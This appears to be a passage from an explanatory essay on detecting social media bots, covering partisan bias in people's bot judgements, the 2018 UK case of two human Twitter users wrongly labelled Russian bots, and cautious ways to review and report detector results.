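Flags based on single tweets also need to be checked on the data at hand, but checking them is harder. Gallwitz and Kreil could recognise people because they read whole account histories and looked for the owners elsewhere. Someone who has only the tweet cannot do this, and rereading the tweet adds no independent evidence. To verify whether a flagged account is a bot, they would have to collect the kind of evidence about the account that the classifier was designed not to need.

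### Seeing bots among political opponents

People also misjudge accounts, and their mistakes tend to align with their politics. *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) asked Americans to rate political tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). In 2019, 491 people rated eight tweets. In 2021, 498 people rated 16 others, half of them from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. The last column gives the gap between the parties in standard deviations.

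| Tweets | Republicans' rating | Democrats' rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, 2019 | 3.69 | 3.17 | 0.46 |
| Conservative, 2019 | 3.82 | 4.39 | 0.49 |
| Liberal, 2021 | 3.70 | 3.39 | 0.38 |
| Conservative, 2021 | 3.85 | 4.17 | 0.38 |

These effects are moderate. If the ratings follow normal curves, a gap of 0.46 means that a random Republican would rate the liberal tweets as more bot-like than a random Democrat would about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Democrats rated conservative tweets as clearly more bot-like than liberal ones, but Republicans rated the two kinds about equally.

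Participants rated the Russian tweets 4.26 on average and the comparison tweets 3.29, so they noticed some difference. Schweitzer and colleagues call the Russian tweets bot tweets, but they also describe the agency as a troll factory, and trolls are people. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that anyone can recognise automation. The gap between the parties doesn't depend on the bot label, because both parties rated the same tweets.

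In another experiment, 498 people read tweets disputing the results of two presidential elections and estimated, on a scale from 0 (humans) to 100 (bots), who had posted them. For tweets supporting Donald Trump in 2020, Democrats averaged 59 and Republicans 43, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. For tweets supporting Hillary Clinton in 2016, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Other experiments support this, though less consistently. *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* (Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues, 2021) had 151 people judge 24 accounts and found the expected bias in only one subgroup of Twitter users. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested 656 people and found that conservative profiles were more confusing. *Not our kind of crowd!*, an experiment with 619 participants, again found that partisan leanings explained systematic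 errors.

Labeling an account a bot can reduce trust in what it posts. Schweitzer and colleagues told some of 500 participants that a bot had posted a tweet praising a politician from the other party, and told the rest that a human had. Trust in the message averaged 1.72 out of 7 in the first group and 3.02 in the second. The first group had also seen a picture of many accounts posting the identical tweet, which may explain part of the gap.

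Partisan suspicion can also make an impartial classifier produce one-sided results. If a man checks the accounts of 200 people who disagree with him, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of humans will label about ten of these opponents as bots. Yang and colleagues report that people misused Botometer to label those they disagreed with as bots.

### Two Twitter users called Russian bots

In April 2018, British newspapers reported a 4,000% rise in Russian bot activity after the poisoning of a former spy in Salisbury and a chemical attack in Syria. The reports came from a government briefing that named two accounts, @Ian56789 and @Partisangirl. News Sniffer, a site that records changes to news stories, preserved an early version of the Guardian's article that called @Ian56789 a bot.

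The published evidence was about how much the accounts posted and how many people they reached. According to STV News' *Kremlin trolls 'ups cyber campaign against Britain'*, @Ian56789 posted 1,300 messages between 7 and 19 April, about 100 a day, and reached 23 million users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Twitter Trolls Spring into Action After Salisbury Attack* called @Partisangirl an "identified bot account" with 2,300 posts in 12 days.

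Neither 100 posts in a day nor 2,300 in 12 days is good evidence of automation. Over 16 waking hours a day, these rates come to about one post every ten minutes and one every five, which someone who mostly retweets can manage. The size of an account's audience is not evidence of who is posting either. The profile of @Ian56789 did look suspicious because its picture showed a well-known fashion model, as al-bab's *How "Ian56" keeps the false flags flying on Twitter* (2018) pointed out.

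Sky News found the owner of one account, a British man, and interviewed him on air. The owner of the other, @Partisangirl, posted a video saying she was human, and Twitter had already verified her account. The Guardian changed "One bot" to "One account". In Channel 4's *How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots*, government sources confirmed that neither account was a bot. They insisted that they had only described the accounts as suspicious and part of a wider disinformation campaign.

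If that is true, the mistake came from reporters rather than a classifier. The government's analysts had monitored many kinds of accounts, and reporters assumed that those on the list were automated. Calling the owner of @Ian56789 a troll did not prevent a different mistake, about who ran the account. Before the interview, the US broadcaster VOA had reported that experts thought the account was a Russian's invention rather than a bot. VOA corrected this in *The "Troll" That Went Public*.

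Channel 4 also notes that both users had spread conspiracy theories and offensive claims. Critics could have challenged those posts without claiming to know who or what had written them.

### Before naming an account

Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their detectors, which predict whether a language model wrote a message, to ban accounts automatically. Because the detectors can misclassify people as bots, the researchers want a human to review any punishment, whether it is based on a single message or an account-level average.

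Human review helps only if the reviewer has evidence beyond the classifier's flag. A moderator who sees a disagreeable tweet beside a high score may be swayed by both, but neither is independent evidence that the account is automated. Reviewers should also look at the timing of posts, the account's conversations and any sign of an owner outside the platform. Cresci and colleagues recommend using several reviewers who follow published rules and grade the degree of automation instead of choosing between "bot" and "human". It would also be sensible to hide the score until the reviewers have decided.

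Contacting the owner is another obvious step and would probably have prevented the errors of 2018. A reply shows that a person is involved, but Cresci and colleagues warn that the person may only be supervising an account that software mostly runs.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser want researchers to publish the identifiers of accounts they count as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil could check the vaccine study only because Dunn and colleagues shared theirs. But a public list titled "bots" would have mislabelled the paediatrician and the medical student. Sharing the list on request, under a heading such as "accounts scoring above 0.5", lets other researchers make the same checks without calling anyone a bot.

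When one of these detectors flags a post, the finding can be reported as a claim about the text alone. An accurate report would be, "The detector scored this text above a cut-off that also flags 5% of human messages in tests on Reddit and Telegram." The 5% is an invented figure, and a real report should give the measured rate and the data behind it. It would also be defensible to write that the text resembles AI-written posts. The score does not justify saying that a bot posted it, because the detector had no information about how the account operates.

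Leaving out a user's name may not protect them, since anyone can search for the exact wording of a public post. If the user's identity doesn't matter to the finding, a paraphrase is safer than a quotation.
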